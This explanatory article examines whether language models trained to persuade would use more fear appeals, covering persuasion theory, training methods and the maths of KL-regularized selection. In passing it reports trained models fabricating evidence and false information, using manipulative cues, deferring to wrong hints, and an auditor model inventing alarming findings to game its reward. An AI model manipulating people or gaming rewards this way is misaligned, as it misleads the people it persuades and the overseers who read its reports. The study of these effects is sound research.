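# Would language models trained to persuade drift toward fear appeals?

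## Fear appeals and persuasion training

A fear appeal is a message that stresses the harm that could come to people, or to something they care about, if they do not follow a recommendation. Warnings about smoking and speeding often take this form, and campaigners use it in public health, politics and advertising. Psychologists have run experiments on fear appeals since the 1950s.

Developers can train language models to write messages that change more minds or draw more clicks. Here, persuasion training means any training or selection of a model's outputs by how much they change beliefs or behaviour. If frightening messages earn more reward than other messages, this training could make them more common, even if nobody tells the model to frighten people. If they earn less, it could make them rarer.

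### The parts of a fear appeal

Much of the vocabulary comes from the extended parallel process model, a theory of why fear appeals succeed or fail that Witte set out in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). A guide from USAID, the US foreign-aid agency, turns the theory into four questions about HIV. How serious would an infection be? How likely is it? Does the proposed protection work? Could the person actually carry it out? A full fear appeal offers an answer to all four and recommends an action. Here is one about vaccination:

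> Flu can turn into pneumonia, and every winter it kills people who were healthy in the autumn. You teach in a crowded school, so you will probably meet the virus this year. Get a flu shot before the end of October. The shot lowers your risk of serious illness, and the pharmacy next to the school gives it in ten minutes without an appointment.

The line about pneumonia and death conveys severity, meaning how bad the harm would be. The line about the crowded school conveys susceptibility, meaning how likely the harm is to reach the reader. The flu shot is the recommended action. The last sentence is an efficacy statement, conveying both that the shot works (response efficacy) and that the reader can easily get one (self-efficacy).

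Small changes in wording can raise or lower each part. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a review that pooled 248 samples from fear appeal experiments, gives the example of two messages about breast cancer. Both state that one woman in fourteen develops the disease, but only one adds that the reader herself runs that risk, which makes it a high-susceptibility message.

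A message can lack an efficacy statement and still be a fear appeal. Take out the harm, though, and what remains is plain advice.

The same review distinguishes depicted fear, which is how much danger the message shows, from how afraid the reader feels. A graphic warning may not frighten a hardened smoker, for example. Researchers have mostly varied the message and assumed that readers felt the intended fear; only 71 of the 248 samples included a direct measure of fear. The distinction is useful for studying language models because anyone with a model's messages can code them for depicted fear without surveying readers.

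### Near relatives

Several other techniques also work through unpleasant consequences, and a careless count would mix them up with fear appeals.

Loss framing means describing a choice by what a person stands to lose rather than gain. Tannenbaum and colleagues point out that fear appeals are loss-framed because they dwell on bad consequences. But not every loss-framed message is a fear appeal. "Skip the flu shot and you miss out on a free coffee" frames the choice as a loss, but missing out on a coffee puts nobody in danger.

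False urgency works on the timing of a decision, whereas a fear appeal needs no deadline. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines false urgency as pressing someone to decide by stressing a short time limit or creating a sense of scarcity. A pharmacy with a fridge full of doses would be using it if it told customers, "Only four doses left, book in the next ten minutes."

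Guilt appeals focus on the reader's own conduct. According to *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023), they lead people to notice that their behaviour falls short of their moral or social standards, and the discomfort moves them to make amends. "Half your class caught flu from you last year because you wouldn't spare ten minutes" is a guilt appeal. Guilt and fear appeals are harder to tell apart when the harm would fall on somebody else. "Your newborn could catch it from you" is a fear appeal, since the reader cares about the baby, but a few words of blame would make it a guilt appeal as well, so a sensible coding scheme lets a message count as both.

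In a threat, such as "Get the shot or I will cut your hours," the speaker would cause the harm, whereas the harm in a fear appeal comes from the virus, which the speaker does not control. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish coercion even from manipulation because coercion forcibly restricts a person's options.

These borders matter because researchers who classify model outputs have drawn them in different places. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, sorted persuasive tactics into 42 strategies. Fear shares one category with guilt, anger and "negative consequences", while framing, time pressure, scarcity and threats each have their own. Akbulut and colleagues give fear its own category, but it covers only exaggerated or invented dangers. An accurate version of the flu message above would not count, even though an honest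 warning can still be a fear appeal. A rise in either category would therefore be a clue about fear appeals, but it would not measure them.

### Four ways to train a model to persuade

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine those probabilities. Most persuasion training changes the weights, but the simplest kind leaves them unchanged and picks the best of several drafts.

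Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this method in experiments in which language models discussed political issues with British adults. They first trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion. At each turn the persuading model wrote 12 drafts, or 20 in a later experiment, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This selection does not change the persuading model, so a frightening draft can be chosen only if the persuading model already writes one.

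Fine-tuning on successful messages changes the model itself. The same team collected 9,270 highly persuasive conversations and adjusted the weights of open models to make similar replies more probable. The models learn to imitate whatever those conversations had in common, which may include features that did nothing to persuade anyone.

Preference optimization also trains a model on less persuasive arguments. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) used arguments whose effect on readers Anthropic had already measured. They paired arguments for the same claim whose effects differed by more than two rating points, and labelled the more persuasive one the winner and the other the loser. Training then made the winner more probable relative to the loser than it had been before this stage, aiming for a fixed margin between the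 two. This method pushes the model toward fear if winners contain more of it than losers, and away from fear if they contain less.

In reinforcement learning the model writes fresh messages, receives a score for each attempt, and has its weights adjusted toward whatever scored well, over and over. Wei and colleagues had small open models play the prosecutor in historical criminal trials from the Old Bailey in London. A simulated receiver, meaning another language model that plays the audience and supplies the reward, took the part of the juror. After each of three rounds it gave a probability of conviction. The reward was

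r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f

where μ₀ is the juror's belief in conviction at the start, μ₃ is the belief after the third round, and r_f is a score for keeping to the required format. Suppose the juror moves from 0.1 to 0.8. The prosecutor earns 0.7 plus the small format term, and it earns exactly that whether it relied on evidence, flattery or fright. This is an outcome-only reward: it depends on the change in the audience and not on how the model achieved it (the format term has no bearing on tactics).

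Reinforcement learning for persuasion is also used commercially. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisers' copy. Meta first trained a reward model on pairs of past ads that differed only in their text, marking the version with more clicks as better. It then trained AdLlama to score well on that reward model, with penalties for long text and for straying too far from the model's starting point. In a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers, click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama than with a model trained only to imitate curated ads.

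### Which outcome earns the reward

"Persuasive" can refer to quite different results, and a developer has to pick one before training starts. For a flu-shot message the options look like this:

| Outcome | What the developer records | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Click | The reader opens the booking page | Whether the reader agrees, or books |
| Stated belief | The reader rates the value of flu shots higher than before | Whether the reader will do anything |
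| Intention | The reader reports a plan to get the shot | Whether the plan survives the week |
| Single act | The reader gets the shot | Whether the reader comes back next year |
| Lasting behaviour | The reader gets a shot every autumn | Little, but the answer takes years |

Developers have an obvious reason to choose from the top of the table, where data are quick to collect and plentiful. Jiang and colleagues say they use clicks as a proxy for purchases, their real target, because purchases are rare and make a much noisier signal. Stated belief is also easy to collect, but changes in it fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in one of their 2025 experiments a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. A reward given at the end of the conversation could not have reflected that loss.

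A developer also can't assume that success on one outcome carries over to another. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI avatars and environmental behaviour, notes in its review of earlier work that effects on beliefs, intentions and behaviour are not interchangeable. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They measured both support for a petition and real signatures, given with a name and email address. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effects on support and signing were almost uncorrelated (0.05). A model trained to raise support might therefore learn different habits from one trained to collect signatures. None of the training runs described above rewarded lasting behaviour.

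### Measuring drift

Drift here means that fear appeals make up a larger share of a model's messages after persuasion training than before. To measure it, a researcher gives the model the same prompts before and after training, codes every message by the same rules, and subtracts the first share from the second. If 30 of 200 vaccination messages are fear appeals before training (15%) and 54 of 200 are afterward (27%), the drift is 12 percentage points. Best-of-several selection doesn't change the model's weights, so the researcher instead compares the share among the selected drafts with the share among all the drafts.

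Wei and colleagues tracked something close to this throughout training. For each of their 42 strategies, they measured a "use rate", the fraction of conversations that contain the strategy at least once. Akbulut and colleagues instead report the fraction of single responses that contain a given cue. The two figures are not directly comparable. If each message has an independent 15% chance of being a fear appeal, a conversation with three messages has a 39% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.85³). Message length can also distort comparisons, because a model that learns to write longer messages has more room for every tactic, including fear appeals.

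The coding is also a weak point. Researchers usually have another language model do it, because there are thousands of messages. The judge that Akbulut and colleagues used was right about 95% of the time on clear examples of manipulative cues, but it matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set chosen for its hard cases. If the error rate stayed constant, these mistakes would make drift harder to measure but would not necessarily create a false appearance of it. It would be worse if training made a model's messages more borderline, because the judge's error rate would then change along with the messages' use of fear appeals.

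### Effect size d

Drift concerns how often a model uses fear, which is separate from how well fear works. Psychologists usually report how well it works as an effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals within the groups vary.

In the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, one group read texts from a model fine-tuned on persuasive arguments, and their attitudes moved by 0.178 on average. Another group read texts from the same model before that fine-tuning, and their attitudes moved by 0.103. The difference is 0.075, and the standard deviation within the groups was about 0.25, so the effect size is modest, at d = 0.075 / 0.25 = 0.30. If the data are bell-shaped, the attitudes of a randomly chosen reader from the first group would have moved further than those of one from the second about 58% of the time,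 compared with 50% if the training had made no difference.

Fear appeals have an average d of 0.29 in the review by Tannenbaum and colleagues, almost the same number. The match is a coincidence, because 0.29 compares people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none at all. It also cannot show whether a model would drift toward fear appeals, because training would reinforce them only if they did better than whatever else the model could have written.

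## Three views of where persuasion training leads

Researchers disagree about how often fear appeals would beat the other messages a model might write. The three predictions are that fear appeals will become more common, that other tactics will crowd them out, and that the result will depend on what the developer rewards. Most of the supporting research is on people rather than models, so each view combines claims that its sources made separately.

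### More fear

The argument that training would lead to more fear appeals starts from evidence that they work. In *There is something to fear* (2015), a University of Illinois news article about the review by Tannenbaum and colleagues, the psychologist Dolores Albarracín, who co-wrote the review, said of fear appeals that there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire". She also called the effect small, but even a small effect may be enough to push a model toward fear appeals when training compares messages thousands of times.

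Fear appeals are also easy to write, though this premise is a plausible guess rather than a finding. "Get it checked, because it could be cancer" takes eight words and no research. An evidence-based case for the same check-up needs survival figures, which a small model may not have learned. The frightening version doesn't have to state anything false, since almost any symptom "could" be something terrible.

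Wei and colleagues conclude that when only the outcome is rewarded, training can favour whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to discover. If that behaviour is appealing to fear, an added penalty for bad tactics may not help. They divide their 42 strategies into 31 "aligned" and 11 "misaligned" ones, and they put appeals to fear in the aligned group, along with time pressure and scarcity. In some later runs, they subtracted 0.3 from the reward for every misaligned strategy a model used. Fear appeals drew no penalty in those runs unless the judge classified them as threats, which was possible because the definition of threats also mentions "negative consequences".

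Models also write frightening messages without any persuasion training. Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy but did not tell it to manipulate anyone. It still used at least one manipulative cue (a feature that bypasses the reader's reasoning, such as an appeal to fear or guilt) in 8.8% of its responses. Appeals to fear were among the most frequent cues. Persuasion training could therefore amplify an existing tendency.

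An experiment with election messages hints that persuasion training might lead to fear appeals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two open models write campaign statements for a simulated audience of 20 personas. The personas chose between pairs of statements, and the majority's choice became a training example. After training, the share of statements with populist rhetoric rose from 26.7% to 30.0% in one model and from 23.0% to 24.5% in the other. One trained model wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our constitution", which depicts a danger. But El and Zou coded the statements for populism and disinformation, not for fear, and a populist message can appeal to anger or pride instead.

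None of these researchers predicts that persuasion training will produce more fear appeals. The prediction comes from putting their findings together.

### What people write when they want to persuade

Language models learn from human writing, so human habits of persuasion matter too. Rocklage, Rucker and Nordgren (2018), in *Persuasion, Emotion, and Language*, tested whether people become more emotional when they want to change someone's mind. They scored adjectives with the Evaluative Lexicon, a word list that earlier participants had rated for emotionality on a scale from 0 to 9. The list also records extremity (how far a word is from neutral). "Wonderful" and "perfect" are about equally positive, but "wonderful" scores 6.98 for emotionality and "perfect" only 4.72.

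In the first experiment, participants wrote a five-star review of one of 20 products sold on Amazon. The researchers asked half of them to persuade readers to buy it and the other half just to describe its good points. In the next three experiments participants listed three to five adjectives instead, and the researchers promised the persuaders a dollar for each later participant who followed their advice. Every time, the people trying to persuade chose more emotional words:

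| Writing task | People compared | Mean emotionality, not asked to persuade | Mean emotionality, asked to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-star product review | 778 | 5.38 | 5.48 |
| Adjectives praising a novel | 288 | 4.71 | 5.06 |
| Adjectives criticising a book | 296 | 3.84 | 4.45 |
| Adjectives praising a restaurant | 380 | 3.97 | 4.17 |

The shift seems to take little thought. In the novel experiment, some participants had to remember an eight-digit number while they wrote, and others a two-digit one. The harder task did not change how emotional the persuaders became.

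The preregistered restaurant experiment also tested whether people adapt to their readers. Some participants learned that they were writing for "The Society for Applied Rationality and Mathematics", a group of scientists, mathematicians and economic analysts. In a pretest, 50 other people had judged that rational appeals would work much better than emotional ones on such a group (an average of 1.26, where 1 meant rational and 5 emotional). The participants still used emotional words, with an average emotionality of 4.18, almost the same as the 4.17 of persuaders who knew nothing about their readers.

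In a last experiment, Rocklage and colleagues looked for the source of the habit. They asked 149 people to sort 49 positive words by whether they associated them with persuading others. The more emotional a word was, the faster people linked it to persuasion, which the researchers take as evidence of a learned association.

Fear plays almost no part in these findings. The emotion was mostly enthusiasm, and the Association for Psychological Science, in *People Use Emotion to Persuade, Even When It Could Backfire*, gives "exciting" and "thrilling" as typical words. Criticism of a book comes closest to a warning, but it doesn't warn of any danger. The differences are also small, only a tenth of a point for the product reviews. In the book and restaurant tasks, the persuaders also chose more extreme words, so part of the shift there may be ordinary exaggeration. The researchers did not measure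 whether the emotional reviews persuaded anyone, and the suggestion that they might backfire with a rational audience comes from earlier studies.

The step from these writers to language models is an inference. A model that has learned to predict human text should reproduce the link between persuasion and emotion, and so use more emotional wording when asked to persuade. If some of that wording is frightening, reinforcement learning can reward it. This would explain why a model uses fear appeals at the start of training, but not whether it uses them more or less as training continues. A model that already writes fear appeals whenever it is asked to persuade might well write fewer once it is rewarded for how well its messages persuade.

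Warnings written by people may be common for reasons that have little to do with whether they work. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2014), in *Threatening communication*, interviewed 33 people involved in Dutch health promotion, including campaign developers, politicians and advertisers. Many wanted to confront people to get their attention, and some developers had supervisors or funders who preferred threatening messages. Support for threats was generally stronger among those further from the work of developing campaigns. If these interviews are typical, some of the warnings in a model's training text are there because a funder preferred them. Rewarding messages for how persuasive they *look* to a rater could bring the same preference into persuasion training. This is also an inference, but developers could check it.

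### Other tactics

Human habits would matter less if training measured real results and fear lost. There are two separate arguments that it would lose.

One view is that facts persuade better than fear. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the amount of factual information in a reply was one of the main drivers of persuasion in their political conversations. Akbulut and colleagues cite similar results from experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. In their own data, appeals to fear were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour. This is only a correlation, and the model may have used fear appeals when participants were already resisting.

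A trained model could also learn which information to reveal. In the theory of Bayesian persuasion, a sender tries to influence a receiver who updates beliefs rationally. Suppose a judge hears 100 cases, knows that 30 of the defendants are guilty, and convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor picks a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, twice as many as are guilty, despite knowing how the test works. The prosecutor does this without lying or appealing to fear.

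Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning can teach models principles of strategic persuasion. They trained a small model to persuade one other language model, and it also became more persuasive to two models that weren't used in its training. This makes it plausible that a model would become more persuasive by choosing which information to reveal. Such a model could still use fear appeals, because some of the facts it can choose from are frightening. For example, a message full of accurate figures about flu deaths is both informative and a fear appeal.

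Invented facts are another alternative to fear appeals, and they are just as easy to write. When Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutors on belief change alone, fabricated evidence was among the tactics whose use increased most.

The other argument is that fear usually fails to change what people do. Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) accept in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* that people who feel threatened want to do something about it, but what they do depends on whether they believe they can cope. A smoker who feels able to quit may quit, but one who feels unable to is more likely to deny or ignore the danger. Kok and colleagues therefore think fear changes behaviour only under "specific, rare circumstances".

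The same critics say real campaigns seldom create those circumstances. An advertising professional in the Dutch interviews defended a photograph of blackened lungs by arguing that smokers can respond by quitting. Peters and colleagues reply that telling people what to do is far from making them feel able to do it. They also cite their own meta-analysis, in which threats affected behaviour only when efficacy was high. If they are right and the reward depends on behaviour, the usual fear appeal would receive little reward and gradually disappear from a model's output.

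Their position is contested. *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* drew seven published commentaries. Health organisations also disagree. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

Even if the critics are right about people, persuasion training might not reduce fear appeals. A model could learn to add the efficacy statements that human campaigns leave out, such as a line about a pharmacy that gives the shot in ten minutes. Training that rewards behaviour change might then favour fear appeals with these statements over those without them, leaving the total share of fear appeals unchanged. The critics also say that threats can strengthen people's intentions without changing their behaviour. If so, a developer who rewards stated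 intentions would be rewarding fear appeals even when they don't change behaviour.

### It depends on the reward

Some of the disagreement shrinks once the outcome is specified. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally helped with information-seeking, word of mouth, attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference in tetanus vaccine uptake between a flipchart with a fear appeal and one without. A single study can't establish that fear appeals fail to increase vaccination, but the reviewers expect their effect to weaken between attention and action. They note that emotional advertising likewise does more for attitudes to a brand than for plans to buy.

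Peters and colleagues cite evidence that medium-to-large changes in what people intend typically produce only small-to-medium changes in what they do. A model trained to increase clicks might therefore learn to frighten people, while the same model trained to increase vaccinations might not.

The audience could matter as much as the outcome. Albarracín told the University of Illinois that fear appeals worked especially well when the audience included more women. Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiments in Britain, the United States and India, and the results in India differed significantly from those in one of the other two countries in 22 of 24 direct comparisons. They measured persuasion as a whole, so it's unclear whether people in India respond differently to fear. Simulated audiences can also change what a model learns. Wei and colleagues trained one prosecutor against a neutral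 juror and another against a stubborn one. By the end, the first used false information in 73% of its games and the second in nearly all of them.

The last condition is how long the behavior must continue. In Albarracín's review, fear appeals worked better when they recommended something people do once, such as getting a vaccination, than when they recommended something people must keep doing. A charity that wants a signature today may find that fear works. An employer who wants workers to wear ear protection for twenty years has to worry that the warnings may stop working, because after a hundred of them most workers can still hear well.

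The starting model can affect the results of training even when the outcome and audience are the same. El and Zou trained two models by the same method on social media posts. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model and fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. Predicting whether training will increase fear appeals may therefore require knowing the starting model as well as the reward.

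The "it depends" view has so many conditions that it may fit any result unless its supporters predict a direction in advance. The evidence on outcomes and time suggests that rewards for clicks and single acts should raise the share of fear appeals, and that rewards for lasting behaviour should raise it less or lower it. A developer could test this by training copies of one model on different rewards and comparing the drift.

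### Where the views part

Four questions separate the three predictions.

1. Does fear beat the best alternative message? Suppose that out of 100 readers, 10 book a flu shot after a plain reminder, 12 after a frightening one and 15 after one with good local figures. Fear works in this example, and training would still move toward the figures. Albarracín herself expects that teaching people the skills they need will usually do more than fear alone.

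2. Is resistance visible to the reward? Some people respond to pressure with reactance, the anger and counter-arguing that follow when they feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose. A click counter records the same zero for a furious reader as for a bored one. A simulated receiver might never become angry at all. The juror in the Old Bailey experiments had instructions to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, which leaves little room for taking offence. If the reward misses resistance, fear will look better to the training process than it really is.

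3. Does training find fear in practice? A tactic can score well and still not spread, either because the model seldom tries it or because something easier comes up first. Experiments on human readers can't settle this. It takes counts of fear appeals from actual training runs.

4. Does the rewarded outcome favour fear? If fear appeals increase under a reward for clicks and decrease under a reward for lasting behaviour, those who say "it depends" are right. If their share moves the same way whatever the developer rewards, one of the simpler predictions is enough.

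## When selection raises the share of fear appeals

For one common kind of persuasion training, a formula shows exactly when the share of fear appeals would rise.

### The formula

Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as Meta did with AdLlama. The penalty helps to keep the model's language fluent. Training then tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

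average reward − β × KL

For a given prompt, such as a request for a message about flu shots, the starting model writes each possible message y with probability p₀(y), and the trained model writes it with probability p(y). The reward for the message is r(y). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the trained model's messages. It is zero if training changed nothing, and it grows as the trained model writes more messages that the starting model would rarely have written. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence, so a large β keeps the trained model close to the starting model.

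The best possible result, p∗(y), is

p∗(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the starting model's messages. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Learning When to Think* (2026), a paper on training models that reason about images, derives the formula with a few lines of calculus. Moving a little probability onto message y adds reward at a rate of r(y) and penalty at a rate of β · (log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + 1). At the optimum, the difference between these rates must be the same for every message, because otherwise moving probability from one message to another would increase the total reward minus penalty. Setting r(y) − β · log(p(y)/p₀(y)) equal to a constant and solving for p(y) gives the formula. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves that the optimum is unique and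 traces its form to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007.

To get from single messages to fear appeals, add up p∗(y) over all the messages that are fear appeals:

new share = old share × (average of exp(r/β) among fear appeals) / Z

The share of fear appeals rises only if the average of exp(r/β) over fear appeals is higher than the average over all messages. The exponential turns small differences in reward into large changes in relative probability. With β = 0.1, if one message earns 0.1 more reward than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7. If it earns 0.4 more, the ratio grows by a factor of 55.

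This condition applies regardless of why fear appeals score well. For example, they may tend to end with a clear instruction, and that instruction may be what persuades people. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) studies this kind of side effect and shows that the change in a trait's share equals the covariance between having the trait and the factor by which training multiplies an output's probability. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection.

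In one experiment, a small model answered four-option arithmetic questions that came with a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half of the training hints were right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test by the end of training. When a quarter or fewer were right, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end. Deference to the user was never rewarded directly, but it had been correlated with correct answers. Similarly, a rise in fear appeals after persuasion training would not prove that fear persuades.

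### Three invented cases

The numbers below are made up, and β is 0.1 throughout. Only differences in reward matter, because adding the same amount to every reward multiplies Z and each message's unnormalized probability by the same factor. The examples therefore give an ordinary message a reward of 0.

Suppose fear appeals make up 10% of the starting model's messages and each earns 0.2 more than any other message. For a fear appeal, exp(r/β) is exp(2), or 7.39, and for the rest it is 1. The average over all messages is

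Z = 0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.64

and the new share of fear appeals is 0.1 × 7.39 / 1.64, or about 45%.

Fear appeals are the best messages available, but the penalty stops their share from rising past 45%. A model that wrote only fear appeals would get a reward of 0.20 and a penalty of 0.23 for moving so far from where it started, which is worse than no training. At 45%, the average reward is 0.09 and the penalty is only 0.04.

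Now give fear some competition. Fear appeals are still 10% of drafts and still earn 0.2, but another 30% are factual messages that earn 0.4. The remaining 60% earn 0. For a factual message exp(r/β) is 54.6, so

Z = 0.1 × 7.39 + 0.3 × 54.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 17.7

Fear appeals, at 7.39, are now far below the average. Their share falls to about 4%, while factual messages make up 92%. These fear appeals still persuade better than ordinary messages, so a psychologist comparing the two would correctly find that they work.

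This result relies on the starting model writing plenty of factual messages. If they were only 1% of drafts, Z would be about 2.2 and the share of fear appeals would rise to 34%. The share rises whenever factual messages start below about 11% of drafts. With factual messages still at 1%, weakening the penalty to β = 0.05 would bring fear appeals down to 15% and factual messages up to 82%, while strengthening it to β = 0.2 would leave fear appeals at 22%. The share of fear appeals can climb under mild optimization and then drop under stronger optimization, so a researcher who measured drift at only one strength could get the long-run direction wrong.

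The last case concerns variation. Fear appeals are again 10% of drafts, and on average they earn exactly what other messages earn. But some are very good and some are terrible: their rewards follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.2. All other messages earn 0. The average of exp(r/β) for a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ is

exp(m/β + σ²/(2β²))

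which here comes to exp(0.04/0.02) = exp(2) = 7.39. That is the same figure as when every fear appeal earned 0.2 extra, so the share again rises to about 45%.

The successes and failures of fear appeals cancel out in the plain average but not in the exponential one. A fear appeal that earns 0.4 gets a weight of 54.6, and one that earns −0.4 gets a weight of 0.02. An ordinary message has a weight of 1, so the failure loses much less weight than the success gains, because a weight can't fall below zero. After training, the model's fear appeals earn 0.4 on average. Only about 2% of them earned that much before training.

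In this setting, variation raises the share of fear appeals as much as an average advantage of σ²/(2β), or 0.2, would. Even if fear appeals did 0.1 worse than other messages on average, their share would grow from 10% to 23%.

Only variation between messages counts, because r(y) is the average reward for a message across readers. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) makes this distinction by splitting each observed reward into the action's true average and random noise. If a warning delights half its readers and enrages the other half, only its average reward enters the formula. Results vary from one fear appeal experiment to another, but that variation mixes differences between messages with differences between audiences, so it can't be used directly as σ. Rewards also vary within other types of message, and the type with the most variation gets the bonus.

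### The starting share

A tactic that the starting model never uses stays at zero, because the formula multiplies everything else by p₀(y). For any other tactic, the final share depends heavily on the starting share. If fear appeals have a reward advantage of 0.2 and no other tactic does better, their share rises from 1% to 7%, from 10% to 45%, or from 50% to 88%.

Real training can depend on the starting share even more than the formula implies, because a model can be rewarded only for messages it writes. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing one exact line from a film. One small model produced the line 0.31% of the time at the start and 0.71% at the end. After they fine-tuned the same model until it produced the line 8% of the time, repeating the reinforcement learning raised the rate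 to 92.5%. A larger model that never produced the line at the start did not learn it.

Rare behavior is probably easier to reinforce in persuasion training than in this setup, because a reward for belief change gives partial credit. Clay and colleagues also tested partial credit, by rewarding text for how closely it resembled the line. A model that started at about 0.5% then reached nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the all-or-nothing reward. Similarly, a model that rarely writes full fear appeals could learn to write them by starting with mild warnings, provided each stronger warning earned a slightly higher reward.

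Fear appeals that start out rare may also become common if training covers a wide range of topics. *Physics of RL*, a toy model of how reward-seeking might emerge, suggests that a general habit can begin rare and still become dominant if the training tasks are varied enough. Appealing to fear looks like such a habit, because a model can warn of harm in a message about vaccines, pensions or house fires, while the facts that persuade people about vaccines don't help with the other two. If the analogy holds, training on many topics would favour fear appeals more than training on one, though nobody seems to have tested this.

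### Picking the best of several drafts

Selecting the best of n drafts involves no β, but it pushes in much the same direction. Here are the invented cases again, with the 12 drafts that Hackenburg and colleagues used in most of their selection experiments:

| Invented case | Share among all drafts | Share after ideal training (β = 0.1) | Share among best-of-12 picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear appeals earn 0.2 more than anything else | 10% | 45% | 72% |
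| Factual messages (30% of drafts) earn more still | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Fear appeals are average but erratic | 10% | 45% | 46% |

The 72% is the chance that at least one of the 12 drafts is a fear appeal, 1 − 0.9¹². When factual messages are available, a fear appeal wins only if none of the 12 drafts is factual, which seldom happens. In the erratic case, half of all fear appeals beat an ordinary message, so each draft has a 5% chance of being a fear appeal that does so. The chance of getting at least one in 12 drafts is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, which nearly matches the 45% from training by coincidence.

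Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking, while training takes the size of an advantage into account. If fear appeals reliably scored 0.001 higher than everything else, best-of-n selection would also pick one 72% of the time, but training with β = 0.1 would raise their share only from 10% to 10.1%.

### When the reward is wrong

We have assumed so far that the reward is accurate. In practice, it is often a reward model's prediction, and strong optimization tends to favor outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. Researchers call this over-optimization.

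Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They optimized language models against imperfect copies of the gold model and scored the results with the original. The gold model's score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then fell.

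A later result describes how far a developer can safely go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger model. The true gain grew roughly with

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more real improvement and risks making things worse. More data helps only slowly: going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling by about 12%. The same law held for best-of-n selection.

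In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found over-optimization even in preference optimization, which uses no separate reward model. They also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Alarming vocabulary is arguably another simple feature, though they did not examine it.

In the erratic case, selection could favor fear appeals because of errors in the reward model. Suppose every fear appeal has the same true effect as an ordinary message, but the reward model overrates some and underrates others, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.2. The formula treats these errors as real differences, so the share of fear appeals rises to 45% and the measured reward goes up, but readers are no more persuaded than before. A reward model trained on few frightening messages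 could plausibly make such errors.

Errors matter most when the reader faces a yes-or-no decision. In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) model framing as setting a person's starting belief, which evidence then updates. They prove that if the evidence stays fixed, a tiny change in the starting belief can cause a jump in the result. For example, the judge described earlier convicts at 50% certainty. With a starting belief of 30%, the judge convicts all 60 defendants whom the test flags. If the framing leaves the starting belief at 29%, the judge considers a flagged defendant only 49% likely to be guilty and convicts nobody. A reward model that predicted the starting belief to within one percentage point could still be wrong about all 60 verdicts.

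A flawed reward has already taught a model to raise false alarms, though the work was unrelated to persuasion campaigns. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an auditor model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two rewards, one for how concerning the findings looked and one for identifying a behaviour they had planted. Both failed because the auditor learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

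## What meta-analyses say about fear appeals

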